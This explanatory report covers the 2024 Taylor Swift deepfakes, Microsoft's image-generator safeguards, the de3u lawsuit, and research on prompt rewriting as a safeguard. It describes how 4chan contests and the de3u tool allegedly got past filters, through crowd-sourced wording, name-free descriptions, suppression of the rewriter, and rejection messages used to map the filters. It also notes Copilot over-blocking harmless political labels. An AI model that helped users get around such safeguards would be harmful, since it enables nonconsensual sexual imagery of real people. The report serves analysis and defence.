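Investigators later examined a thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where the first sexual AI picture of Swift appeared on 6 January 2024. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, established the date, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). The pictures reportedly reached the messaging app Telegram on 17 January and X a day later. They drew millions of views, and X blocked searches for Swift's name for several days.

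On 25 January, the technology news site 404 Media reported that the pictures had come to X from a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women. It said only that at least one of the group's tools was a free Microsoft generator, as quoted in Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, identifies the tool as Designer and reports that people on 4chan and in a Telegram channel were using it to make pictures of celebrities.

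This is good evidence that these groups used Designer for sexual pictures, but weaker evidence that Designer made any particular picture, because the groups had more than one tool. Graphika found a 4chan thread that encouraged people to get around the safeguards of DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator.

Columbia Journalism Review, citing 404 Media, later went further than that outlet's first report and wrote that Designer had generated the images. According to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*, Microsoft said it had found no evidence of this, though it strengthened Designer's safeguards anyway. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that OpenAI denied the pictures came from ChatGPT or its API. That denial doesn't cover Designer, which was Microsoft's product but ran on OpenAI's generator.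 Designer may well have made some of the viral pictures, but these accounts don't trace any particular picture to it.

### A daily contest to beat the filters

For weeks before the pictures spread, 4chan users had held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. Participants tried to make sexual images of famous women, and many actresses, singers and politicians appeared in the thread more often than Swift. Other participants complimented those who succeeded and asked for their prompts. The filters sometimes held, and one participant complained that a prompt meant to produce a nude image of a celebrity had shown the celebrity in a swimsuit.

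A contest of this kind is harder to stop than one person acting alone. Suppose that each attempt has a probability q of getting past the filters, and that the group makes n independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For illustration, if the filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts, q is 0.01, and 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because participants learn from one another's failures, which probably helps them. Once someone succeeds and shares the prompt, the others can use it until the company notices.

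Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said the participants enjoyed the challenge itself and treated each new restriction as another obstacle to overcome.

### Microsoft's changes and the "generic girls"

On Friday 26 January, Microsoft told 404 Media that it was investigating, and that people who repeatedly tried to make forbidden content might lose access. By the following Monday, it had added protections to Designer. According to VentureBeat, 404 Media found that previously effective techniques no longer worked. Microsoft referred to stronger safety systems in its statements but did not explain what it had changed.

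Some of the best evidence of the change comes from users' complaints. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes one, found by 404 Media, that the names of several celebrities were "all just showing generic girls now of similar looks/ethnicity".

If the complaint is accurate, Designer had stopped drawing the named women but still accepted the requests. A rewriter that removed names would have this effect, and ChatGPT had used one since October 2023. But Microsoft could also have swapped listed names for stock phrases without using a language model, or changed how the generator responded to the names. The complaint is also ambiguous about whether the women in the images resembled the celebrities or only one another. If each woman drawn shared the named celebrity's ethnicity, some part of the system was probably still using information about that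 celebrity.

Replacing a name can make the filter harder to detect than refusing the request does. A refusal immediately shows a contest participant that the filter caught something, while a picture of a stranger may leave them unsure whether the wording failed or the generator drew a poor likeness. This advantage seems to have been modest here, since users soon worked out that names were being replaced. Replacement also leaves the rest of the request unchanged. A sexual picture of an invented woman would still have broken Microsoft's rules, so Designer needed other filters to stop it.

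Neil Turkewitz, a former music-industry executive, objected that protections for celebrities might leave less famous people exposed. A list of blocked names would do little for them. But a text-only generator has seldom learned what a private person looks like, so people who target someone they know usually need a tool that accepts photographs.

*Abusing Athletes*, a 2026 Graphika report by López G., describes such tools. Users of the same 4chan boards post photographs of women who aren't famous, and others make fake nudes of them with face-swapping or "undressing" programs. During the 2026 Winter Olympics, users targeted five athletes with small add-on files that help a model running on a personal computer reproduce a particular person's appearance. López G. attributes the change in methods partly to stronger moderation of mainstream models. The restrictions therefore had some effect, but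 part of the abuse moved to models with no company wrapper.

### An engineer reports a different problem

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, had raised concerns about DALL-E 3 before the Swift pictures appeared. GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3* gives the dates up to the end of January:

| Date | What Jones did |
|---|---|
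| 1 December 2023 | Reported a vulnerability to managers and to Microsoft's internal security system |
| 9 December | Sent the details to OpenAI through its website |
| 14 December | Posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3, and later deleted it |
| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two US senators, a member of Congress and Washington state's attorney general |
| February | Met US Senate staff |
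| 6 March | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Microsoft's board |

Microsoft's security team closed the case the day it received the report. It replied that the problem did not seem to affect the company's network or user accounts, and suggested that Jones contact OpenAI. McDuffie had received a similar answer in October. Both had used channels designed for conventional security flaws, which were not suited to reports of prompts that produce forbidden images.

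Microsoft and OpenAI also gave conflicting impressions of who was responsible. Microsoft referred Jones to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI product, but OpenAI had told Bellingcat that Microsoft handled safety for its own version. Jones says that OpenAI never replied to him.

According to Jones, a manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the LinkedIn post and would explain why later. He deleted it and asked repeatedly for the explanation over the following month, but did not get one.

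In January, Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated and the technique did not get past their safety systems. Microsoft said one of its senior product leaders had passed the report on to OpenAI. Jones didn't publish the technique, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Jones and the companies may also have disagreed about what counts as getting past a safety system. If the technique produced disturbing pictures that the filters were never meant to stop, Jones could reasonably call that a safety failure, while the companies could say that nobody had bypassed a filter.

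In his March letters, Jones raised another problem, which the companies' January denials had not addressed. He wrote to the FTC that Copilot Designer added harmful content to harmless requests. The prompt "car accident", for example, tended to produce some pictures that included a sexually objectified woman. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) lists other subjects from the letter, including violence, political bias, underage drinking, drug use, conspiracy theories and misuse of trademarks. Jones had collected more than 200 examples of concerning images, according to WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images*. The examples show that the problem occurred repeatedly, but a failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of attempts.

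Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to market it only to adults. He had asked for a "Mature 17+" rating on the Android app, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*. He also asked Microsoft's board to investigate why the company marketed such products without telling consumers about known risks, and how it handled reports about responsible AI.

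Microsoft replied that it appreciated the testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. Shortly before Jones wrote, the FTC had opened an unrelated inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. News coverage that week reported no regulatory action on the image tool.

### What Microsoft blocked in March

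Within two days of the letters, Copilot was refusing several terms it had accepted before. They included "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft also added a warning that repeated violations could lead to suspension. It told CNBC that it was continuously monitoring the system and adding controls to strengthen its filters.

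Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* reproduces two kinds of refusal. When its reporter asked for a picture of "a pro choice person", and then of "a pro life person", the reply said that some words may have triggered an automatic block and that this sometimes happened to safe content. When CNBC asked for children playing assassins with assault rifles, Copilot replied in the first person that such an image was against its "ethical principles" and Microsoft's policies. The first reply looks like the result of an input filter and the second like a chat refusal, so Copilot probably had a word filter and, separately, a chat model that could decline requests.

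The changes left much of Jones's complaint unresolved. CNBC still got pictures of car accidents with pools of blood and mutilated faces. When it asked for an "automobile accident", some pictures showed women in revealing, lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars.

Windows Central's reporter typed the same two words and got a refusal, then asked for the picture in a full sentence and got several, none showing women in lacy clothing. The reporter concluded that rephrasing could trick the tool. That is possible, but one attempt with each wording is little evidence. Copilot also had to detect whether a user wanted a picture, and Microsoft gave requests that begin "draw me a …" as an example of how it did this. The full sentence may simply have made it clearer that the reporter wanted a picture.

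### One generator in two wrappers

Jones told the Associated Press that the core problem was in DALL-E 3, but that ChatGPT users wouldn't get the same harmful images because OpenAI and Microsoft had added different safeguards. In his view, ChatGPT's safeguards already addressed many of Copilot Designer's problems. If he is right, comparing the two products is close to an experiment that changes only the software around the image generator.

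Fowler's column offers some support, since OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked McDuffie's wording, while Microsoft's tool had produced violent pictures from it. But McDuffie had found this wording by experimenting with Microsoft's filters. A prompt chosen because it gets past one company's filters is likely to do worse on another's, even if both are equally good. The same caution applies to Fowler's finding that all but one of about six competitors refused it. A fair comparison would require sending both products many prompts that nobody had tuned to either.

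Other tests suggest that the difference did not extend to every kind of content. Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware had reported in January that both Copilot Designer and DALL-E readily made offensive pictures of copyrighted characters. But he also found that Microsoft's tool had fewer guardrails than some competitors and drew copyrighted characters even for neutral prompts such as "video game plumber".

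The wrappers may have differed in the safeguards that OpenAI added outside the DALL-E 3 model. In its January statement, OpenAI described the filtering of training images, and classifiers that steer the generator away from harmful pictures, as parts of the model itself. It listed other measures as additions to ChatGPT and its programming interface, such as refusing requests that name public figures, checking messages and filtering finished pictures. Microsoft may therefore have received some protection with the generator and had to build the rest itself.

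The car accident pictures complicate this account because OpenAI had introduced the steering to reduce this kind of unrequested suggestive content. Microsoft may not have used the steering, or may have set it less strictly. The classifier may also have accepted a picture of a woman in lacy clothing because it was not explicit.

Rewriting is another possible cause. ChatGPT would normally have expanded "car accident" into several sentences about the vehicles, road and weather, which would have made an irrelevant woman less likely to appear in the image. However, its rewriter sometimes added unrequested people too.

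Microsoft disclosed less about its image prompts than OpenAI did, so it is hard to choose between these explanations. When someone wrote to Copilot, a language model received the message along with the recent conversation, search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's name for its instructions to the model. Microsoft also described "prompt enrichment", in which the model could add detail to an ambiguous prompt, and the revised text would then appear in the user's chat history. But Microsoft described enrichment for Copilot as a whole and called the results "revised queries", so it may have meant web searches rather than image prompts.

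Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* says Designer blocks prompts that could lead to a harmful picture and also blocks harmful pictures themselves. Microsoft's *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers* covers both Designer and the Copilot website. It mentions testing changes to a product's metaprompt but doesn't specify how either product used a metaprompt for images. The "ethnically ambiguous" labels from 2023 don't show whether Microsoft still added words to prompts in 2024 or whether it also rewrote prompts for safety.

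| | ChatGPT | Copilot chat | Designer's own page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the generator's prompt | GPT-4 | Perhaps a language model; Microsoft's description is general | Unknown; some evidence of added words and replaced names |
| Checks on the request | Chat refusals, classifiers and blocklists | Classifiers and a word filter, and apparently chat refusals | A block on risky prompts |
| Check on the picture | Output classifiers | Designer's block on harmful pictures | A block on harmful pictures |
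| Could users read the rewritten prompt? | Yes, by clicking on the picture | Perhaps, in the chat history | Unknown |

The two routes to Microsoft's generator may also have differed. If requests on Designer's own page went straight to the filters, no chat model could decline them or notice a suspicious purpose behind innocent wording. A test on that page would then be weak evidence about Copilot, but the press often treated the two as one product. It is also unknown whether Microsoft and OpenAI ran the same version of DALL-E 3 with the same settings. Jones's comparison is plausible, but it does not establish that rewriting in particular made ChatGPT safer.

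### Why word blocks are quick and brittle

Blocking a word is an attractive fix after bad publicity. A company can do it without retraining a model, the change can reach every user at once, and staff can confirm within minutes that the prompt reported in the press no longer works. That speed matters when people are sharing a harmful prompt. In January, it would have been hard to justify leaving a known method open for weeks while engineers trained a better classifier.

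But the list only covers wordings that somebody has thought of. The unwanted women that appeared for "car accident" also appeared when CNBC, without trying to evade the list, requested an "automobile accident". McDuffie had much the same experience in December, even though Microsoft had promised to catch similar prompts as well as the original.

Words are also a poor guide to which requests are harmful. "Pro choice" and "pro life" are ordinary political labels, and a portrait of somebody who holds either view is harmless. Copilot Designer was at fault for adding disturbing scenes to these labels, but the fix stopped users from asking for the portraits. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* describes how Bing Image Creator refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius". A picture of Julius Caesar is harmless, and users could still get one by using the shorter name.

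An output filter is better for catching a sexualised woman in a crash scene because it doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. Microsoft had such a filter, but it evidently missed some pictures, and improving it takes longer than blocking a word. Engineers need examples of what to catch and must check that the filter doesn't start rejecting ordinary pictures of women or cars. Microsoft can use a word block in the meantime, but should remove it once the filter is fixed, or users will keep getting refusals for a fault that no longer exists.

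Suspending people who repeatedly try to make forbidden pictures limits the number of attempts, n in the earlier formula, so a filter that catches most of them becomes more useful. The penalty is fair only if the filter rarely flags harmless requests, which was doubtful for one that flagged "pro life". Suspension also depends on the company knowing who is making the request, and the people Microsoft later sued over the de3u tool had allegedly used stolen Azure keys.

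## Microsoft's lawsuit over the de3u tool

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make forbidden pictures on Azure. An API key is a secret string of characters that a customer's program sends with each request to prove it may use the service. Microsoft concluded that somebody had stolen the keys. On 19 December it sued ten people it had not yet identified in a federal court in Virginia.

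By the following February, Microsoft could name four people. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 27 February, also describes the purpose of Azure's prompt rewriting and a tool, de3u, that tried to suppress it. The complaint gives only Microsoft's account, and its claims about the defendants are allegations, not court findings.

### The alleged network

Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139. *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, a Microsoft blog post about the amended complaint, divides the group's members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several prices; and users, who made the images. De3u let users access DALL-E on Azure through a simple interface, without writing code. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had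 not consented.

Microsoft believes that, of the four named defendants, Phát Phùng Tấn lives in Vietnam, Ricky Yuen in Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak in the United Kingdom and Arian Yadegarnia in Iran. It alleges that Yadegarnia controlled the de3u website and code, and links the other three to related software and stolen credentials. It also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, but kept the right to sue again.

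Seven alleged users remain unnamed. Microsoft accuses four of them of making sexual images of celebrities. The other three allegedly accessed Azure without permission but do not appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. They may just have wanted free images, and Microsoft alleges that avoiding payment was one purpose of the scheme.

Microsoft's blog post and complaint differ on how the group got the keys. In the blog post, Microsoft says members collected credentials that customers had accidentally made public. In the complaint, it says the precise method is unknown and mentions accidental exposure and data breaches as ways keys can leak.

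The stolen keys also weakened a safeguard that depends on knowing who the customer is. Azure tracked how often and how seriously each customer's requests broke the rules. Microsoft's staff could review flagged material, warn the customer by email and eventually suspend the account. When a thief uses the key, the warning goes to the victim, and a suspension cuts off the victim's programs. Microsoft cancelled and replaced the affected keys, and believes the abuse would otherwise have continued after September 2024.

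### Azure's rewriting, as Microsoft described it to the court

Microsoft lists prompt transformation among the technical measures that protect its service, along with content filters, blocklists and content credentials (metadata identifying a picture as AI-made). It told the court that Azure transformed every DALL-E prompt by default to make it safer. It named the risk categories as diversity (presumably the risk of unrepresentative pictures of people), deceptive pictures of political candidates, depictions of public figures, and protected material, "and others". The description leaves out that rewriting was also meant to improve the pictures.

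Later in the complaint, Microsoft alleges that de3u was "designed to try to prevent" Azure from revising a user's prompt. Here it says revision can happen, for example, when a prompt contains words that trigger the content filter. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that Azure transformed all prompts, which fits Microsoft's help page and the skyline example much better. If Azure revised only suspicious prompts, trying to prevent revision would itself be suspicious. But since Azure revised all prompts, a person might also try to prevent it for a harmless reason, such as getting a plainer picture of a sunflower.

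Microsoft further alleges that de3u detected and reported when Azure rejected a prompt for breaking its content policy. Even if the rewriter leaves a name in a prompt, the input filter can still block it, so a user who wants a forbidden likeness needs wording that the rewriter doesn't alter and the filter doesn't recognise. Reports of rejections help the user find such wording. Microsoft claims that these features, together with the unlawful access, let the defendants work out how to get around its safeguards.

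It is unclear how much the suppression of rewriting contributed. Microsoft does not state how often it worked, and in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, a request to use prompts verbatim left only 41% of them unchanged. Suppression alone cannot explain the sexual images, because Azure also checked finished pictures for sexual content by default. Either the pictures passed that check, or it must have been less strict on some of the accounts. Customers could adjust their filters to some extent, and Microsoft let approved customers control them fully, but the complaint does not give the settings on those accounts.

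Outsiders cannot settle the question because Microsoft kept the pictures and prompts out of its filings to stop them from spreading. It also withheld the celebrities' names to protect their privacy. Both decisions are sensible, but they mean the public has to rely on Microsoft's description of what the tool achieved.

### What an attacker learns from a rejection

Besides returning revised prompts, Azure notified developers when it blocked something. It returned an error if it classified a prompt as inappropriate, and it labeled the response differently if a filter removed some of the result. Developers could therefore often tell at which stage a request had failed.

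CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that, according to Microsoft, the defendants used such information to identify phrases that the filters flagged and then find language that got past them. Each answer shows whether the filter blocks a particular prompt. With enough answers, even somebody who has never seen the blocklist or the classifier can work out roughly what the filter blocks.

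Knowing the stage of a failure can save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that a request must pass one check on its text and another on its picture. The attacker has k options for dealing with the first and m for the second, and only one of each works. If the service reports only success or failure, the attacker may have to try every combination. If it also reports which check failed, the attacker can solve the two problems separately:

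worst case without the stage: k × m attempts

worst case with the stage: about k + m attempts

With 20 options for each check, that is 400 attempts without detailed errors and about 40 with them. Real filters are less simple, because changing the words usually changes the picture too, and more than one option may work. But the example shows why detailed errors help an attacker even when they don't reveal the forbidden word.

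The revised prompt also gives information about requests that succeed. When Designer began showing "generic girls" instead of celebrities, users had to infer from the faces what had happened. A developer on Azure could check whether the celebrity's name remained in the revised prompt. If it did, and the picture still showed a stranger, the likely cause was the generator rather than the rewriter.

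Honest developers need the same information for much the same reason. If an app for illustrating children's stories gets no picture for a harmless scene, its developer needs to know whether to change the wording or ask for a different composition. The arithmetic above applies here too, and this developer is likely to give up much sooner than someone determined to make a forbidden picture. If a picture arrives but looks wrong, the developer can check the revised prompt to see whether the rewriter was responsible.

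Hiding the reasons for refusals would slow attackers down, but they would still get some feedback from seeing whether a picture arrived. It would also make over-refusals harder to diagnose and report. A reasonable compromise is to tell users the stage and general category of the problem but not the exact phrase that caused it, and to watch for accounts that send long runs of rejected prompts and small variations on them.

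Azure's abuse monitoring already looked for patterns of this kind. Stolen keys make the results harder to interpret because the attempts appear under legitimate customers' names, possibly across several accounts. But a burst of rejections from a customer with no history of abuse is good evidence that someone else has its key. Microsoft has not disclosed what alerted it in July 2024.

### Would the law treat a rewriter as a security measure?

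Microsoft makes seven claims, five under federal law and two under the law of Virginia:

| Claim | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Entering Azure's computers without authorisation and causing losses of at least $5,000 |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), circumvention | Getting past the measures that control access to Microsoft's copyrighted software |
| DMCA, trafficking | Supplying technology and services designed mainly for such circumvention |
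| Lanham Act (trademarks) | Making or distributing harmful images whose metadata named Microsoft as their source |
| Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act | Running an enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with access credentials |
| Trespass to chattels (Virginia) | Using Microsoft's computers without permission |
| Tortious interference (Virginia) | Disrupting Microsoft's contracts with customers by using up the customers' funds |

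The two DMCA claims come closest to addressing whether defeating a rewriter counts as defeating a security measure, but Microsoft doesn't mention prompt transformation in either. The claims concern measures that control access to copyrighted works, which here are Microsoft's programs, not the pictures. Microsoft identifies its system of API keys as the main access control. It also alleges that the defendants circumvented its content filters and so reached parts of its software they couldn't otherwise have accessed.

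Microsoft describes rewriting to the court as a safety measure but does not ask for damages specifically because someone defeated it. That was probably prudent, because a rewriter is not much like a lock. An API key is like one, since a program cannot use the service without it. A filter is less so, but it can at least block a request. The rewriter passes on some version of every prompt it receives. Someone who gets it to leave a prompt unchanged has still used it, and has gained a different picture rather than access to a program.

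However, the DMCA claims include the software that implements Microsoft's "abuse and content filtering policies", and Microsoft could argue that rewriting is part of that software. It could also argue that suppressing revision was one step in getting past the filters, even if it would not be unlawful by itself. The court could accept this without deciding whether a rewriter alone controls access to anything.

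Most of the case does not require such a decision, because the keys were stolen. If Microsoft proves that the defendants used other people's keys, it will have established the core of its computer fraud claim, whatever happened to the prompts. A victory on that ground would therefore clarify little about the legal position of a paying customer who asks for a prompt to be used word for word.

For paying customers, the contract is more relevant. The Microsoft Customer Agreement, which the complaint quotes, forbids them to "work around any technical limitations" in a product unless the agreement or the product's documentation expressly permits it. In mid-2024, Microsoft's documentation still included a sentence customers could use to reduce rewriting, so those who used it had a good argument that Microsoft had given permission. That argument weakened when Microsoft removed the sentence. The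 complaint's seven claims do not include breach of contract, presumably because the defendants allegedly used accounts that belonged to others.

Under the DMCA, Microsoft asks for either its actual losses or $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. It makes the same request for at least 2,500 acts of trafficking. Even if Microsoft wins, it may have trouble collecting the money from people in Iran or Vietnam.

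### The seized website and the case in 2026

Microsoft probably didn't sue mainly for money. Soon after it filed the suit, the court issued a temporary restraining order that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and later a preliminary injunction. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft redirected the site's traffic to its own servers for analysis. The court also let Microsoft start collecting evidence from others earlier than usual. The case became public on 10 January 2025, when the court unsealed the filings.

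According to Microsoft, people in the group's online channels then speculated about who the defendants were. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One anonymous email described a service with more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have had reasons to exaggerate.

Microsoft presents this reaction as proof that lawsuits deter such groups. The reaction shows that some members were alarmed, but not that people made fewer abusive pictures. In the complaint, Microsoft warns that the defendants would probably resume if they got new keys, and alleges that the network had also targeted other companies, including Google. In *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (January 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the suit a positive move but was not sure it would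 matter in the end.

Public information about the case largely stops in early 2025. In its February blog post, Microsoft said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions against cybercrime with entries up to June 2026, records the seizure but no judgment, settlement or arrest in this case. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for members of other groups, so Microsoft would probably have included similar results in this case. The six reports linked in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 955* are all from 2025.

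The suit may still be pending, or it may have ended without publicity. If the defendants never respond, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment, in which a court rules without hearing the other side. That could give Microsoft a permanent injunction, but nobody would have argued in court that a prompt rewriter is not an access control.

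## Controlled tests of rewriting as a safeguard

Microsoft told the court that rewriting made DALL-E prompts safer, but it gave no measurements. OpenAI had published measurements for ChatGPT, but only with all its safeguards working together. Outside researchers have tested rewriting more directly by sending the same requests to the same image generator with and without rewriting. They mostly used open generators, which they could run themselves and control at every step.

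### Why removing a character's name is not enough

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether rewriting prompts keeps copyrighted characters out of pictures. The image generators it used are now old, but the experiment still shows why removing a character's name from the prompt may not be enough.

The researchers asked for 50 characters by name, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, and gave the pictures two scores. The detection score is the number of the 50 characters that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images, recognised in the pictures. GPT-4V agreed with the majority of human annotators on 82.5% of a sample of 200 pictures.

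The consistency score measures whether a picture still shows the general kind of thing the user asked for. For Mickey Mouse, another model estimated the probability that the picture showed a cartoon mouse. Without this score, a generator could do well by drawing something random. Pictures averaged about 0.75 when the name in the prompt was spelled correctly and 0.33 when it had three wrong letters.

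When the researchers sent the names straight to Playground v2.5, their main generator, it drew about 30 of the 50 characters. They had GPT-4 rewrite the requests, using instructions adapted from the leaked DALL-E rules to describe a clearly different character in about 60 words, without naming or describing the copyrighted one. With the rewritten prompts, Playground drew about 14 of the copyrighted characters. Consistency rose from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the longer prompts contained more detail.

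Rewriting removed about half of the characters. In the paper's example of a rewritten request for Mario, GPT-4 left out the name but kept the moustache, cap and clothing colours, although it had been told to invent a different character.

Such a description can still produce the character if its words often appeared beside the character's name in the training captions. He and colleagues call this "indirect anchoring". Playground still generated about 24 of the 50 characters from 60-word descriptions that omitted their names. Prompts of five words that often appeared with a character's name in LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, worked almost as well. Words chosen from text-only collections were mostly less effective, which supports the explanation that the association comes from training captions.

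Rewrites that failed contained an average of 0.67 of a character's top five caption words, compared with 0.39 for those that succeeded. But at that average, at least a third of the failures contained none of the five, so a longer list of banned words would not have solved the problem.

Rewrites closer in meaning to the character's name were also more likely to produce the character. The researchers made 100 rewrites for each character and ranked them by how close their numerical representations were to the name's. The closest rewrites produced 20 of the characters, and the most distant produced 12. A rewriter can therefore reduce the risk by moving further from the request, but even the most distant descriptions often produced the character.

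DALL-E 3 blocked the characters' names, but published attacks, including the long descriptions in this study, have got past its combined safeguards.

### What negative prompts added

He and colleagues also tried negative prompts, which list things the generator should leave out. The generator receives this list separately from the main prompt and subtracts its influence, which avoids the trouble generators have with negation.

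At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, once for the prompt p and once for the negative prompt n, and combines the two predictions:

ε = w · ε(p) + (1 − w) · ε(n)

The researchers set w to 3 for Playground, so the prediction for the prompt p has a weight of 3 and the prediction for the negative prompt n has a weight of −2. These weights steer the picture towards p and away from n. The table shows how many of the 50 characters appeared, averaged over three runs.

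| Negative prompt | Name as the prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| The name and ten associated words | 20.7 | 4.3 |

The generic negative prompt "copyrighted character" did not help, presumably because it describes nothing specific to avoid. The specific negative prompts worked much better with rewriting than without it. With both, consistency was 0.81, so the pictures still showed the general kind of character. The combination also worked on three other image generators, reducing the number of characters generated from between 25 and 34 to fewer than five. A video generator improved less, from 28 to 11.

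To use this method, a system has to identify which character to avoid, even when the user only describes it. He et al. assumed in their main experiment that the system could do this, and tested separately whether a language model could recognise such requests. The model detected 94% of descriptions of copyrighted characters and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary prompts. A false alarm does little harm because the user still gets a picture.

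The generator must also accept a negative prompt. ChatGPT's tool call to DALL-E 3 apparently had no field for one in 2023, so the rewriter could pass information about the request only through the prompt itself.

Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), of the reinsurer Munich Re, retested the same 50 characters using human judges in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*. Their rewriting replaced each name with ten descriptive words, and their negative prompt was the name. They also added instructions to make the character original and legally distinct. The table gives the share of characters that the judges considered infringing.

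| Method | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name with negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Rewriting and negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, with originality instructions | 0% | 2–4% | 4–6% |

Two percentage points equal one character, so the small differences in the last row mean little. The main result from 2024 still holds up, which is that rewriting helps on its own and works much better with a negative prompt. But results from one generator may not apply to another. When the prompt still contained the character's name, adding instructions to be original reduced infringement from 68% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 2, but only from 78% to 72% on Stable Diffusion 3.

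The two studies differ on how much users lose when negative prompts are added. He and colleagues found almost no loss of consistency, while Sarna and colleagues found that relevance could fall by about 15% and that some pictures contained only a background. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. Sarna and colleagues compared each picture with a list of the character's features, such as Batman's cape, mask and utility belt, so a picture that avoids looking like Batman will tend to score lower.

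The better measure depends on the user. A parent who wants a cartoon mouse for a birthday card may be happy with an unfamiliar one, but a child who asked for Mickey Mouse probably won't be. Neither study asked users whether they would accept the substitute.

### Rewriting according to the kind of risk

Copyrighted characters are a fairly simple case because the rewriter always has the same task. Zhao and colleagues designed VALOR to handle several kinds of unsafe request. When a check finds a problem, VALOR gives a language model instructions for that kind of problem.

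The list of blocked words has more than 150 terms. To catch paraphrases, VALOR compares a numerical representation of the prompt with those of known unsafe phrases, and counts a cosine similarity above 0.32 as a match.

It flags an act in a sensitive place only if the prompt is close to an entry on a list of places and to an entry on a list of acts. A request for a party at a war memorial might meet both conditions. It finds prohibitions by analysing the prompt's grammar for a word such as "forbidden" that applies to an unsafe activity.

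VALOR then chooses the prompt p as follows:

p = u, if no check finds a risk

p = R(u, sₖ), if the checks find a risk of kind k

Again, u is the user's text, and sₖ is the set of instructions for that risk. For sexual, violent or otherwise harmful content, the language model must remove the harmful part and may use artistic expressions or metaphors instead. For an act in the wrong place, it can suggest another setting or more respectful behaviour. For a prohibition, it must ask for a sign with a crossed-out symbol, so that the generator does not draw the forbidden activity.

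In the paper's description, the new prompt replaces the old one only if it passes a follow-up safety check, but the published pseudocode omits this check and goes straight to making the picture. VALOR then checks the picture and, if it is unsafe, adds a request for a safe illustration style to the prompt and makes another. The pseudocode records whether this second picture is safe but returns it either way. A real product would have to block a picture that failed again.

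Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR on I2P, a collection of real prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows the share of pictures from the sexual prompts that were safe, with a small Llama model as the rewriter.

| Generator | Without VALOR | With VALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.9% | 90.7% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 78.7% | 92.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 72.2% | 94.7% |
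| PixArt-α | 93.7% | 98.7% |

In a comparison with other safety methods, VALOR reached 92.7% on the sexual prompts, and RECE, which removes concepts from the generator itself, reached 92.9%. Another table in the paper lists VALOR at 100% on what appears to be the same test, so the exact figure is uncertain. On prompts taken from the message board 4chan, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6%.

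VALOR seems to have preserved the content of requests better than RECE did. On the sexual prompts, pictures scored 27.7 for matching their prompts with VALOR and 21.1 with RECE, compared with 26.7 for the unprotected generator. But the definition of the score doesn't specify whether pictures were compared with the user's prompt or the rewritten one, and a picture can match a rewritten prompt without being what the user wanted. For harmless captions, which VALOR mostly leaves alone, the score was the same with and without it.

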